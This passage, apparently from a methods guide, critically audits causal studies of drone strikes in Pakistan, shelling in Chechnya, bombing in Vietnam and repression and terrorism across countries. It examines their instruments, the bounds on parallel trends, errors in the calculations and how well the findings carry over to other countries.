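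The article describes the first result as a decrease of about five percentage points. A number of attacks cannot fall by percentage points, but an advisor could easily copy the phrase. The article also gives the outcome as attacks per 1,000 residents, which cannot be right. An average agency had about 420,000 people, so a fall of 0.049 per 1,000 would mean about 20 fewer attacks a week, when agencies averaged only 0.88. If the scale is per 100,000 residents, the coefficient means about 0.2 fewer attacks a week. That fits the article's comparison of 0.88 attacks in an average week with 0.68 in a week with a strike, a drop of nearly a quarter.

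The argument that this is an effect rests on the timing of strikes. Johnston and Sarbahi argue that the exact week of a strike is close to random, because bad weather, a shortage of armed drones or an official's work schedule can delay it into the next week. They are inconsistent about how strongly this supports a causal claim. Early in the article they write that strikes "have successfully curbed deadly terrorist attacks", but in the conclusion they "urge caution in inferring causality", so an AI summary could accurately quote either passage.

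Weekly totals, like the monthly ones for Israel, don't show the order of events within each period. When Johnston and Sarbahi added strikes from the five preceding weeks, which clearly came before the attacks, none of the earlier strikes had a statistically significant association with the number of attacks.

A less obvious problem is that the week effects can make a strike that increases violence appear to reduce it. Suppose a strike in North Waziristan enrages militants across the region and adds one attack in each of the other six agencies, but disrupts the local group enough that the number of attacks in North Waziristan doesn't change. The model compares the struck agency with the others in the same week, so its estimate is −1, although the strike caused six attacks. Johnston and Sarbahi looked for displaced violence up to 150 kilometres away and found no significant increase. Their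 comparison excludes attacks in the rest of Pakistan.

### How wind becomes an estimate

Mahmood and Jetter doubted that the timing of strikes was random. A militant group choosing a new leader holds meetings, which makes its members easier to hit, and it probably carries out fewer attacks in the meantime. Quiet weeks would then follow strikes that had not caused them. To avoid this bias, they used wind as an instrumental variable, reasoning that strong gusts keep drones from striking and do not otherwise affect terrorism.

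The method is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose calm days average 0.12 strikes and windy days 0.07, and that 3.00 attacks follow on the day after a calm day but only 2.90 after a windy one. The first stage is the instrument's effect on the policy, here 0.05 fewer strikes. The reduced form is the instrument's effect on the outcome, here 0.10 fewer attacks. If wind matters only because it stops strikes, then the 0.05 missing strikes must account for all of the 0.10 missing attacks, and each strike causes

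−0.10 / −0.05 = 2 attacks.

The military chose its strike days carefully, but this does not bias the estimate because the analyst never compares days with strikes to days without them.

Mahmood and Jetter used the day's strongest gust at Miran Shah, a town in North Waziristan, where 71% of the strikes took place, as an instrument for drone strikes. In the 2019 paper, a 10 km/h stronger gust was associated with 0.021 fewer strikes that day, compared with an average of 0.10 a day. They report significantly fewer attacks after windier days, and their estimates imply that the same increase in wind was followed by about 0.092 fewer attacks a day over the next week (the reduced form). Dividing 0.092 by 0.021 gives 4.4 additional attacks a day for each strike. An ordinary regression on the same data, without the instrument, gave −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

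This ratio measures the effect of only those strikes that went ahead in calm air but would not have in a strong wind, which economists call a local average treatment effect. A strike on a senior commander whom the CIA has tracked for months may go ahead in almost any weather, and if so, it contributes nothing to the estimate. If the military postponed a strike from a windy Tuesday to a calm Thursday, the ratio compares striking now with striking two days later. A minister who wants to know what all 420 strikes did has to assume that the weather-sensitive ones were typical.

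### If wind has another route to terrorism

An instrument must satisfy two conditions. One is relevance, meaning that it shifts the policy, and an analyst can test this. A US military guide gave 15 knots, about 28 km/h, as the strongest crosswind a typical drone could handle, and gusts at Miran Shah exceeded that on 989 of the 4,018 days. The first-stage F-statistic, which measures how strongly the instrument predicts the policy, was 12.3 in the 2019 paper and 19.4 in the published version, both above the customary minimum of 10.

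The exclusion restriction is harder to check. A dust storm might keep a bomber off the roads or empty the market he planned to attack, in which case wind prevents some attacks directly. The invented example shows how much this can change the estimate.

| Attacks that wind itself prevents | Change in attacks left for the missing strikes to explain | Estimated effect of one strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | +2.0 |
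| 0.04 | −0.06 | +1.2 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | +0.02 | −0.4 |

With a direct effect of 0.12, windy days should have had 0.12 fewer attacks, but they had only 0.10 fewer. Having fewer strikes must then have added 0.02 attacks, which means strikes reduce terrorism. This direct effect is only 4% of the three attacks on an ordinary day, but it reverses the conclusion because the first stage is so small. Dividing by a first stage of 0.05 multiplies any error in the reduced form by twenty.

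The real first stage magnifies errors even more. If a 10 km/h increase in wind gusts directly prevented 0.092 attacks a day, about 3% of Pakistan's daily average of 2.85, the 2019 estimate would fall to zero.

Mahmood and Jetter looked for such a route by relating wind to attacks on the same day. They found 0.005 fewer attacks for each additional km/h, with a standard error of 0.005, and concluded that wind had no systematic effect. But for gusts 10 km/h stronger, the 95% interval runs from about 0.15 fewer attacks to 0.05 more, which includes the 0.092 fewer that would eliminate the result. The test is therefore too imprecise to show that the restriction holds. It also doesn't show that the restriction fails, because a same-day effect would carry over into the following week only if the wind lasted or disrupted preparations.

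Some evidence supports using wind as the instrument. Wind at Miran Shah is very unlikely to prevent a bombing in Karachi, and Mahmood and Jetter found that attacks increased outside FATA as well as inside it. They also found no link between wind and Pakistani military operations. Another possible violation would make their estimate too low. Wind presumably grounds surveillance drones as well as armed ones, and if militants move more freely when no drones are overhead, windy days bring extra attacks that partly hide the backlash to strikes. Judging which of these routes matters takes knowledge of drones and militants, and AI systems that specify their own instruments also make errors at this step.

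### More attacks than Pakistan recorded

The share of terrorist attacks attributed to drone strikes needs a separate check. Mahmood and Jetter multiplied 4.377 attacks by about 0.10 strikes a day to get 0.44 to 0.46 attacks, or 16% of the daily average. They then applied that share to Pakistan's 18,524 terrorism deaths to get 2,964.

But 4.377 is the increase per day throughout a seven-day window, and the 16% figure counts only one day of each strike's effect. Over all seven days, one strike would cause about 31 attacks, and 420 strikes would cause about 12,900. That is more than the 11,461 attacks of any kind that Pakistan recorded in those eleven years.

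With the later estimate of 2.93, the one-day calculation gives 11% and the seven-day calculation gives 75%. Neither is close to the published 19%, so an auditor would have to find out which estimate and calculation produced that figure before letting an advisor repeat it.

The excess grows with longer windows. Mahmood and Jetter found that the daily increase stayed roughly constant for up to 60 days after a strike, which they took as a sign that militants were carrying out additional attacks, not just bringing planned ones forward. At about four a day for 60 days, each strike would cause some 260 attacks, and the whole campaign would have caused nearly ten times as many as Pakistan suffered. This may be partly because windy days come in spells, so a coefficient for one day's strikes also picks up the effect of strikes that did not happen on the days around it. A slow change over months or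 years that happened to coincide with changes in the wind would produce the same pattern.

### What changed when others reran the analysis

Mahmood and Jetter (2022) had posted a public replication package for *Gone with the wind*, and Haddad and colleagues reproduced every table and figure in the article. They then tried four variations on the main result.

| Check | Estimate per strike | Standard error |
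|---|---|---|
| Published model | 2.93 | 1.02 |
| No control variables | 7.52 | 2.28 |
| Same model in different software | 2.93 | 1.02 |
| Controls chosen by an algorithm | 2.56 | 0.94 |
| Separate adjustment for each year | −3.74 | 5.11 |

Reporting that the finding survived three of four checks would be accurate but quite misleading. Rerunning the model in other software tests only for computing errors. The yearly adjustment tests whether the instrument works, and with that adjustment the F-statistic fell from 19.4 to 1.06.

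With that adjustment, the model compares each day only with other days in the same year. Within years, windier days did not have fewer strikes. The coefficient of wind on strikes went from −0.0028 to +0.0006 (standard error 0.0006). The new 95% interval excludes the old estimate, so the change is not just a loss of precision. Haddad and colleagues found that the original relationship came from calmer years having more strikes, and that in 2013 and 2014 strikes were somewhat more common on windier days.

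This removes most of the case for using wind as an instrument, which was that gusts disrupt flights from one day to the next. That should hold within any single year. A comparison between years relies on only eleven years. The number of strikes rose and fell with American policy, while terrorism in Pakistan rose until early 2013 and then declined, and a straight-line trend cannot capture either pattern. If less windy years had more terrorism for unrelated reasons, drones would appear to have an effect even if they had none. The estimates are consistent with this, since they shrink from 7.5 with no controls to 4.4 with a few measures of recent attacks and 2.9 with more detailed ones.

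Wind cannot identify the effect of strikes once the model allows for differences between years, so the −3.74 does not show that strikes reduced terrorism. The instrument is then so weak that the calculation divides by a number close to zero, which makes the results erratic. They range from −7 to −15 for the other time windows, and the seven-day estimate changes to +13 when average wind speed replaces gusts.

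The replication comment also contains errors. For 14-day periods with yearly adjustments, it reports an estimate of −15.3, a standard error of 1.45 and a p-value of 0.71. These are inconsistent, because an estimate ten times its standard error would have a p-value near zero. The same standard error appears for 14-day periods in the comment's table of the original results, so somebody probably copied it by mistake. An AI advisor that extracted the estimate and standard error but not the p-value would report overwhelming evidence that drone strikes prevent terrorism.

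### Clouds, a closed airbase and suicide bombings

In *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan*, Saeed and Spagat replaced wind with two instruments that they found predicted strikes better. The first was cloud cover multiplied by rainfall in North Waziristan, since drone crews need to see their targets and laser-guided missiles need a clear line of sight. The second was the closure of Shamsi airbase, which the US had used for drone missions until November 2011. Pakistan shut it after NATO forces accidentally killed 24 Pakistani soldiers.

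Using weekly data from July 2008 to the end of 2016, they estimated that each strike in North Waziristan caused about 0.4 suicide bombings in the same week and at least one within a month. They attributed 27% to 33% of all suicide bombings to the strikes. As in the wind study, an ordinary regression gave an estimate close to zero (−0.04).

The instruments easily pass the usual test of strength, with an F-statistic of 49 in the fuller models, but much of that strength seems to come from the airbase closure. In a test of whether each instrument adds anything to the other, the score was 29 for the closure and 6 for the weather. Because the closure instrument switches on once and stays on, it amounts to a comparison of the periods before and after November 2011. Anything else that changed militancy after that date violates the exclusion restriction, including the quarrel between Pakistan and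 the United States that led to the closure. Saeed and Spagat adjusted for three Pakistani military offensives and for the years 2011 to 2013, which deals with some of these changes.

They also tested whether the two instruments gave consistent estimates, since a disagreement can reveal a faulty instrument, and found no sign of a problem (p = 0.60). The estimates can agree because both instruments are valid, because they share a bias, or because one is too weak for the test to detect a disagreement.

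The monthly figure is implausibly large too. Each week, North Waziristan averaged 0.67 strikes and Pakistan averaged 0.92 suicide bombings. If each strike causes 0.37 bombings in the same week, strikes account for 27% of bombings. If each causes 1.55 over four weeks, one of the estimates for that window, they account for 113%. The published share is based on the same-week effect, so an advisor who cited "one bombing within a month" alongside "about 30% of bombings" would be combining figures that imply different totals.

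Relying on secondary summaries is also risky. Saeed and Spagat report that Mahmood and Jetter found roughly four additional attacks over the seven days after a strike. Mahmood and Jetter estimated four a day, so the summary's figure is too low by a factor of seven.

### Leaders hit and leaders missed

To avoid the question of when the US chose to strike, Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, compared strikes with each other. Drones targeted recognised leaders of militant groups 45 times between 2004 and 2015, and 15 of those strikes killed the leader. Whether a missile killed its target often depended on luck, such as whether he had just left the building. Rigterink therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a group's attacks after a strike killed its leader with the change after a leader survived one.

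Groups carried out more attacks after a drone strike killed a leader than after a strike missed. The difference was statistically significant only in the second, third and sixth months, when attacks were 48%, 70% and 53% higher. Hits and misses were similar on nearly everything Rigterink measured, including earlier drone activity and the leader's importance. They differed in date, because hits became more common over time, so she adjusted for each month separately. Trends in the groups' attacks did not differ before the strikes, which supports the assumption of parallel trends.

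The weak point is how Rigterink defined a group. She counted attacks by al-Qaida's branches around the world as attacks by al-Qaida. Of the 1,849 attacks counted this way, the core organisation and its branch in the Indian subcontinent carried out 44. Nearly all the rest took place under the names of al-Qaida in Iraq, in the Arabian Peninsula and in the Islamic Maghreb. When she counted only the 44, the effect disappeared (p = 0.72 for all months together).

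Rigterink includes the branches because some of their leaders spent time in FATA, al-Qaida's central leadership tried to control them, and weakening them was one purpose of the strikes. These are reasonable grounds, but the claim that killing leaders in Pakistan increases terrorism then depends heavily on violence in Iraq, Yemen and North Africa, where much else was happening. She acknowledges that a reader who rejects the broader definition may have to conclude that there was no effect.

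### Which disagreements the estimands explain

Some of these results can be true together, because a strike might suppress attacks in the agency it hits and provoke them elsewhere. Saeed and Spagat found most of the response in suicide bombings between 100 and 300 kilometres from North Waziristan, largely outside the area that Johnston and Sarbahi examined. Mahmood and Jetter found more attacks within FATA, but this is also compatible with a relative fall in the struck agency, because Johnston and Sarbahi's week effects remove any increase that all seven agencies share.

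The findings on leaders differ in timing as well as place. Johnston and Sarbahi associated the death of a leader with fewer attacks in the same agency that week. Rigterink found increases two to six months later, counting a group's attacks worldwide. Her comparison also cannot show whether drone strikes themselves reduce terrorism, since every case she compared involved a strike.

None of the three designs that find backlash measures the effect of having a drone programme. According to Saeed and Spagat, Mir and Moore credit the programme with a large reduction in violence and attribute 75% of it to anticipation, as militants restricted their movements and stopped trusting one another. Militants remain afraid when the wind rises or a missile misses, so designs that rely on those events do not capture this effect. A government deciding whether to end the programme needs an estimate that includes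 it, but a commander deciding whether to fire today does not.

Other conflicts remain even after these allowances. Mahmood and Jetter found no significant increase in suicide attacks in the two months after a strike and suggested that bombers might take longer to prepare. Saeed and Spagat found at least one additional bombing within a month. Both studied the whole country over largely the same years and used weather as an instrument, so different estimands explain little of the gap, and most of it must come from the choice of instrument or terrorism database.

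The deepest disagreement is over why strikes happened when they did. If their timing was close to random, as Johnston and Sarbahi argued, an ordinary regression on the national data should be roughly right, and it finds no detectable effect. For Mahmood and Jetter's estimate to be right, that regression must be wrong by about four attacks a day, which is more than Pakistan's daily average. Strikes that depended on the weather could have had a different effect from the rest, but the difference could hardly be that large. The two accounts of the timing cannot both be right, and the wind data cannot show which one is wrong, because wind does not predict strikes within any year.

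## Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

Outsiders can only guess why American drones struck when they did, but researchers know more about why some places were hit and others weren't in Chechnya and South Vietnam. Russian gunners in Chechnya fired many of their shells at random times, and the US military in South Vietnam chose bombing targets partly from security scores that a computer had rounded. These facts allowed two studies that were more careful than most in this field. Yet the Chechnya study found fewer insurgent attacks after shelling, while the Vietnam study found a stronger insurgency after bombing.

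### Matched villages in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on Chechen settlements between June 2000 and December 2005. The artillery fired from two bases that had 147 settlements in range, and it hit 73 of them at least once.

Lyall gives separate reasons for treating each base's targeting as close to random. Soldiers at Shali, who fired 71% of the strikes, practised "harassment and interdiction", meaning they fired barrages at random intervals on random days, without any sign of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous for insurgents. Lyall attributes the shelling from Khankala mainly to drunkenness and accidents, citing prosecutions of soldiers and the testimony of officers and villagers. He also compared the settlements on eight characteristics, including population, poverty, altitude and the presence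 of a Russian garrison. None of them predicted which settlements would be shelled much better than chance.

He accepted that the army might still have aimed at villages it knew to be troublesome, so he also used matching, pairing each shelled village with a similar one that was not shelled. The villages in each pair were similar on the eight characteristics and in the number of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps (operations to seal off a village and search for insurgents) in the previous 90 days. For example, he paired Sharo-Argun, a village of 540 people that the Russians shelled on 5 June 2005, with Guni, which had 710. Both were poor and lay in districts aligned with the same rebel commander, and neither had had an insurgent attack or a sweep in the previous 90 days.

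| | Attacks in the 90 days before | Attacks in the 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched villages | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −0.61 − (−0.10) = −0.51 attacks, or 24% of the earlier level in shelled villages. The 95% interval runs from about −0.84 to −0.18. Lyall also looked for a backlash after the most harmful strikes and found that strikes that killed or wounded people were associated with fewer later attacks.

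Lyall calculated that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks and the deaths of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen. The shells killed at least 265 people, and he calls the tactic morally abhorrent and a war crime. An advisor that gave a minister only the 24% figure would leave out most of the deaths.

### How random was the shelling?

Firing on random days doesn't make the choice of villages random. If every strike had been equally likely to hit any of the 147 settlements, 159 strikes would have hit about 97 different ones, but they hit only 73. Lyall's averages also imply that the 22 settlements with a Russian garrison received 41 strikes and the other 125 received 118, so garrisoned places had about twice as many each. This may not reflect deliberate targeting, since larger settlements are easier to hit and observers there may report more of the shelling. Even so, settlements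 did not all have the same chance of being hit. Matching adjusts for garrisons and population, but not for anything unrecorded that made the gunners return to the same places.

Lyall's checks do not rule out that the army shelled villages in response to attacks. He shows that strikes were spread evenly over the days of the week, which makes payday drinking an unlikely cause, but shelling in response to attacks could produce the same pattern. Before matching, shelled and unshelled settlements differed in poverty and religious affiliation by just under his limit of a quarter of a standard deviation.

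Lyall's description of the design became more cautious. The working paper of *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* had the subtitle "Evidence from a Natural Experiment" and called the strikes random. The published subtitle is "Evidence from Chechnya", and Lyall explains in a note that matching takes the study outside the framework of a natural experiment. An advisor that found only the working paper would repeat a label that he later dropped. It might also count Siroky and Dzutsati as a second source for the claim that the barrages were random, but they cite Lyall and a Soviet-era work that he had also used.

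Matching can even introduce a bias if the army shelled villages after unusually violent periods. Suppose a village normally has 1.5 attacks in three months but has just had 2.1, and the army shells it. Its matched partner has 2.1 attacks in every three-month period. Even if the shelling had no effect, the first village would probably return to 1.5 while its partner stayed at 2.1, and the analyst would report an effect of −0.6. Random timing would prevent this, so the study depends on the account of harassment fire even after matching. Attack counts from earlier periods would help to show whether violence in the shelled villages was unusually high before the strikes, but Lyall reports only one 90-day window before each strike.

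### Three months after a strike

A count that stops after 90 days would also miss slower retaliation, such as attacks by a boy who joins the insurgents a year after his brother dies in a barrage. Lyall responded by studying how soon each village had its first attack. These attacks were most likely in the two weeks after a strike, and hardly any village had its first attack after day 75.

A village that averages about two attacks in 90 days will usually have one within weeks, whatever effect the shelling had. The date of the first attack is therefore weak evidence about whether new recruits will increase the number of attacks the following year. Lyall also warns against extending the 90-day result to the long-term outcome of a war.

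He dealt better with the possibility that insurgents had moved to nearby settlements. Attacks fell by 0.12 in settlements within five kilometres of a shelled village and by 0.10 in those near its matched partner, so there was no sign that attacks had shifted there.

### What if the trends were not parallel?

Lyall's estimate assumes that the shelled and matched villages would have followed parallel trends without the shelling. Researchers usually check this kind of assumption by testing whether the groups moved together before the policy, and proceed if they find no significant difference. But Roth found that in many published studies, a divergence that the test would miss half the time could produce a bias about as large as the estimated effect. Trends that were parallel before the policy can also diverge afterward for other reasons, for example if another policy begins at the same time.

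Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a range. They start from the equation

estimate = effect of the policy + difference in trends.

Before the policy begins its effect is zero, assuming nobody acted in anticipation, so any gap that opens between the groups must be a difference in trends. The analyst then assumes that later differences are at most M times as large as the biggest earlier one:

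|change in the gap after the policy| ≤ M × largest earlier change in the gap,

where each change is from one period to the next.

Suppose a government shells some districts, and the estimate for the first period afterwards is −0.9 attacks. The largest earlier departure from parallel trends was 0.5. Ignoring sampling error, the possible effects are as follows.

| M | Largest departure allowed | Range for the effect |
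|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly parallel) | 0 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.4 to −0.4 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | −1.8 to 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.9 to +0.1 |

If the later departure is no larger than the earlier one, the shelling reduced attacks by at least 0.4. If it could be twice as large, the data don't determine whether the shelling reduced or increased attacks. The conclusion that it reduced them holds if M, the maximum ratio of the later departure to the earlier one, is below 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. A memo should report this limit beside the estimate.

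The data don't determine the right value of M. Rambachan and Roth suggest 1 as a natural benchmark when there are similar numbers of periods before and after the policy. That would be too low if the government began shelling because of an exceptional threat, or launched a ground offensive in the same week. Software can calculate the ranges, and AI auditors can automate other checks of parallel trends, but somebody who knows the conflict still has to defend the choice of M.

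The range also widens over time, because each period can add a new departure to the previous one. With M = 1, the gap could reach 1.0 by the second period. An estimate of −0.9 for that period would be consistent with any effect from −1.9 to +0.1, so the same assumption would no longer be enough to determine the sign.

Sometimes the earlier pattern justifies a different assumption. If attacks in the shelled districts had been falling steadily by 0.5 a period relative to the others, the analyst might expect the decline to continue. That decline would account for −0.5 of the estimate and leave an effect of −0.4. Rambachan and Roth allow for this by limiting how much the slope of the difference between the groups can change from one period to the next, instead of limiting the size of the departure from parallel trends.

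When shelling reaches different places at different times, as in Chechnya, the average for two periods before the shelling may cover different villages from the average for two periods after it. Liu (2025) shows that bounds calculated from such averages can mislead, and therefore sets the bounds separately for each group of places that the policy reached at the same time.

Nobody can calculate these bounds from Lyall's published averages, because measuring an earlier change takes at least two periods before the strike. Overturning his point estimate would require attacks in the shelled villages to have fallen by 0.51 more than in the matched villages for some reason other than the shelling. That difference is large, about five times the fall in the matched villages, but the example of the village with 1.5 attacks shows how one could arise.

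### How a rounded score directed bombs

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) uses a regression discontinuity to study American bombing in South Vietnam. From July 1969, American advisers answered 169 questions about conditions in each hamlet, a small settlement within a village. A computer turned the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each score to a whole number, and combined the results into one security grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Military planners received only the final grade, which was one of several factors in deciding where to send aircraft.

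Rounding the scores created cutoffs between grades. In a simplified version with two scores, a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49, which round to 5 and 4, receives a B, while one with scores of 4.7 and 4.50, which both round to 5, receives an A. Planners would regard the first hamlet as less secure, even though the two are almost identical. Dell and Querubin found the formulas among uncatalogued military documents, recalculated the unrounded scores, and compared hamlets just above and just below the cutoffs.

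They fitted an equation that, without its other controls, has the form

outcome = α + γ × below cutoff + slope × distance from cutoff + error,

with a separate slope on each side. Less secure hamlets generally had more bombing and more insurgents, and the slopes account for this gradual relationship. The coefficient γ measures the sudden jump at the cutoff, which the gradual relationship cannot explain.

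A lower grade made bombing more likely without guaranteeing it, so Dell and Querubin used the cutoff as an instrument, much as Mahmood and Jetter used wind. Over the rest of the American war, the share of months with bombing or artillery fire near populated areas was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a cutoff than in hamlets just above it. The average share was 26%. The estimates imply that the share of months with an insurgent attack was also about 1.44 points higher in the hamlets just below. Dividing 1.44 by 4.4 gives 0.33, the estimated increase in the monthly chance of an insurgent attack if a hamlet went from being bombed in no months to being bombed in every month.

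Several facts make the cutoff more credible than the wind instrument. The advisers could hardly have pushed a hamlet across a cutoff on purpose, because they never saw the unrounded scores and the formulas were classified. Hamlets on either side had similar levels of bombing and insurgent activity beforehand. During a 1969 pilot, the computer calculated the grades but nobody circulated them, and falling below a cutoff had no effect on bombing. Dell and Querubin also found no immediate difference in ground troop movements or development aid, which supports the exclusion restriction.

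The cutoff between C and D provides a further check, because hamlets on both sides of it had about a 50% chance of a strike in a given month. The grade made no difference to bombing there, so if bombing caused the effects on security, they should appear mainly at the other three cutoffs. They did, though some of these estimates are imprecise.

### What bombing did to the insurgency

The table shows the estimated effect, in percentage points, of moving from no bombing to the average amount. The Viet Cong were the communist insurgents.

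| | Average | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong presence | 19% | +15 | +4 to +26 |
| Active village guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 | +5 to +49 |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 | +6 to +45 |
| Attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | −1 to +18 |

All four estimates are positive, but their intervals are wide. The estimate for attacks, the outcome closest to Lyall's, is not significant at the usual 5% level. An advisor could easily pick the estimate for guerrilla squads because it is the most striking. To guard against such selection, Dell and Querubin combined the security questions into a single index. They found that average bombing reduced a hamlet's probability of belonging to the more secure group by 17 percentage points, from an average of 68%. That result is significant at the 1% level.

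The figures in the table are also extrapolations. The cutoff changed bombing by 4.4 points, and Dell and Querubin multiplied the effect by about six to estimate the effect of a 26-point change. This scaling is correct only if each additional month of bombing has the same effect as the last. They note that hamlets with no bombing were rare, so the data contain few examples of the starting point in this comparison.

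The long-run estimates describe the whole sequence of events that began with a lower grade, not the effect of the bombing alone. Worse security lowered a hamlet's next grade, which attracted more bombing, and American and South Vietnamese ground troops later operated more often near the bombed hamlets. The estimates are therefore useful to a planner who expects the same sequence, but less useful to one who would bomb a village once and keep troops away.

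Dell and Querubin used another discontinuity to compare military strategies. US Marines commanded the region north of a boundary and put more emphasis on development aid and small units living among villagers. The Army commanded the region to the south and relied more on firepower. Among hamlets within 25 kilometres of the line, the probability of an insurgent attack was 48 percentage points lower on the Marines' side. This comparison is less convincing than the one based on rounding, because everything that distinguished the Marines from the Army changed at the same line. Dell and Querubin found that most of the other differences were modest but could not rule out all of them.

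An earlier study, *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011), also found that bombing helped the insurgents, shifting control of hamlets towards the Viet Cong. According to Dell and Querubin, Kocher and colleagues used the insurgents' strength in July and August 1969 as an instrument for bombing in September. Insurgents who were strong in August would probably have been strong in October without any bombing, so this instrument very likely violates the exclusion restriction. Kocher and colleagues also used matching, which does not rely on the instrument. But their study and Dell and Querubin's both draw on the Hamlet Evaluation System, so the agreement between them is weaker support than it would be if they had used separate records.

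### Applying either result elsewhere

In Vietnam, average bombing had already reduced the probability of belonging to the more secure group by 19 percentage points in the first quarter after the grades came out. This makes it hard to reconcile the two wars by saying that bombardment works for three months and backfires later.

Lyall's own theory suggests another explanation. He argued that shelling can turn villagers against insurgents who cannot protect them, and that weak groups without outside support cannot ignore this anger because they depend on those villagers. The Chechen insurgents fought in small groups organised mostly by village. The Viet Cong had a political organisation in the countryside, close ties to the earlier struggle against French rule, and Soviet warnings of bombers heading for their headquarters. They could probably survive villagers' anger more easily than the Chechen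 insurgents could, or direct it at the Americans. But the wars also differed in the weapons used, the scale of the bombardment and the nationality of the army, and comparing two cases cannot show which difference mattered.

Even an unbiased estimate from one country can have the wrong sign in another. Suppose shelling a village prevents one attack on average where the insurgents are weak and adds half an attack where they are strong. In a country where insurgents are weak in 80% of villages, the average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7 attacks per village. In a country where they are weak in only 20%, the average effect is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.2, so shelling increases attacks.

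To correct for this, an analyst must know which characteristics change the effect, measure them in both countries, and recalculate the average effect with the new proportions. Villages of the same type must also respond alike in both countries, and the original study must include every type found in the new one. The Vietnam study provides little evidence about the most dangerous places, because only 3% of its observations lie near the cutoff between D and E, and the advisers did not collect data in hamlets under Viet Cong control. It also effectively excludes strikes for which planners had detailed intelligence, since those would have gone ahead whatever the grade.

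Lyall argued that his result was relevant beyond Chechnya because the war there resembled many other civil wars. About two-thirds of civil wars since 1945 were at least partly ethnic, and Chechnya's income per head was between those of Afghanistan and Iraq. These similarities support his argument only if ethnicity and income determine how people respond to shelling, which the study does not test.

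When a finding is applied elsewhere, a change of tactic matters at least as much as a change of country. Random harassment fire gives villagers no way to avoid the next barrage. In Vietnam, the Americans used leaflets to warn villagers that aircraft would destroy their homes if they supported the Viet Cong. This implied that villagers could avoid bombing by withholding support, although unarmed people could hardly expel armed insurgents. Missile strikes on a known commander differ from both tactics.

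The amount of force may matter too. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace* describes Zhukov's study of Chechnya from 2000 to 2012, which suggests that a government does worst with moderate repression, enough to provoke people but too little to stop them from fighting. If so, an effect measured at one level of force could reverse at another.

The decade of a conflict matters mainly because it affects how accurate the weapons are. Half the bombs from a common American bomber in Vietnam landed more than 447 feet from the target, so an attack on insurgents could easily hit a neighbouring family. More accurate weapons should cause less anger among civilians, unless insurgents respond by living closer to them.

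Newswise's *Aerial Bombing Can Swell the Ranks of Insurgents* presented the study by Kocher and colleagues as a lesson for NATO planners in Afghanistan. Pepinsky, one of the three researchers, told The Cornell Daily Sun (2011) that he hoped the military would release more data so that scholars could study Afghanistan and Iraq directly. Dell and Querubin cite a comparison of those two wars, which found that civilian casualties caused by counterinsurgency forces were associated with more insurgent violence over the following six weeks to six months in Afghanistan, but not in Iraq.

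## Country comparisons and the problem of hidden confounders

An advisor that cannot safely apply a result from Chechnya or Vietnam to another country may turn to studies that compare many countries. It might then write, "Countries that repress suffer more terrorism." As a description, this has some support. Walsh and Piazza found less terrorism where governments respected physical integrity rights in a sample of 195 countries, although their causal reading failed Hafner-Burton and Shapiro's placebo test. But a minister will probably read the advisor's sentence as a forecast of what would happen if her own government repressed more. That forecast depends on what she means by repression, what kind of country she governs, and why the governments in the data repressed.

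### Kinds of repression and kinds of regime

In *Repression and Terrorism*, Piazza (2015) examined how nine kinds of repression related to domestic terrorism in 149 countries from 1981 to 2006. Repression that closes off peaceful dissent or sharpens group grievances was associated with more terrorism, but repression that makes terrorism harder or riskier did not discernibly reduce it.

"No discernible effect" can mean that an estimate is precise and close to zero or that it is too imprecise to be informative, and only the confidence interval shows which. Testing nine kinds also creates nine chances of a false positive.

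A third possibility is that opposite effects cancel out. Daxecker and Hess (2012), in *Repression Hurts*, studied 539 terrorist groups in 85 countries between 1976 and 2006. They estimated the hazard of a group ending, which is the rate at which groups still active come to an end. Repression, on a scale from 1 to 5, had no significant association with this hazard across all countries. They then let the association vary with a country's democracy score, which runs from −10 to +10. In this model, each additional point of repression multiplies the hazard by

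1.121 × 0.976^(democracy score).

The table shows what happens when repression rises from 1.5 to 4.5. In a full democracy, with a democracy score of 10, the result is 0.88, so groups end less often. At a score of −3 it is 1.21, so they end more often. The direction changes at a score of about 4.7. The durations come from a second model of the same data.

| Democracy score | Change in hazard of ending | Expected life of a group |
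|---|---|---|
| 10 | −33% | from 13.5 to 20.6 years |
| −3 | +76% | from 25.5 to 12.9 years |

Daxecker and Hess attribute the difference to legitimacy. A democratic government that uses harsh measures loses cooperation and support it depends on, while an authoritarian government has less of either to lose. If they are right, the advisor's claim is true for democracies but backwards for many other countries.

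The statistics are less decisive than the table suggests. The significant interaction term (z = −2.69) is evidence that repression works differently in the two kinds of regime, but it does not establish that either effect differs from zero, and Daxecker and Hess give no confidence interval for either. "Ending" also includes splintering, which accounts for 106 of the 322 groups that ended, and members of a splintered group may keep fighting under another name. The results held when Daxecker and Hess excluded splinter groups and when they used attacks as the outcome.

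They also concluded that repression makes victory for the terrorists more likely in democracies, but their coefficients give little support for this. In the model of group victories, each point of repression multiplies the hazard by 0.437 × 1.088^(democracy score), which is 1.02 in a full democracy and 0.86 at a score of 8. Repression is therefore associated with almost no change in group victories in the most democratic countries and with fewer victories everywhere else. The positive interaction means only that this reduction shrinks as democracy increases. The estimate is also based on only 21 victories.

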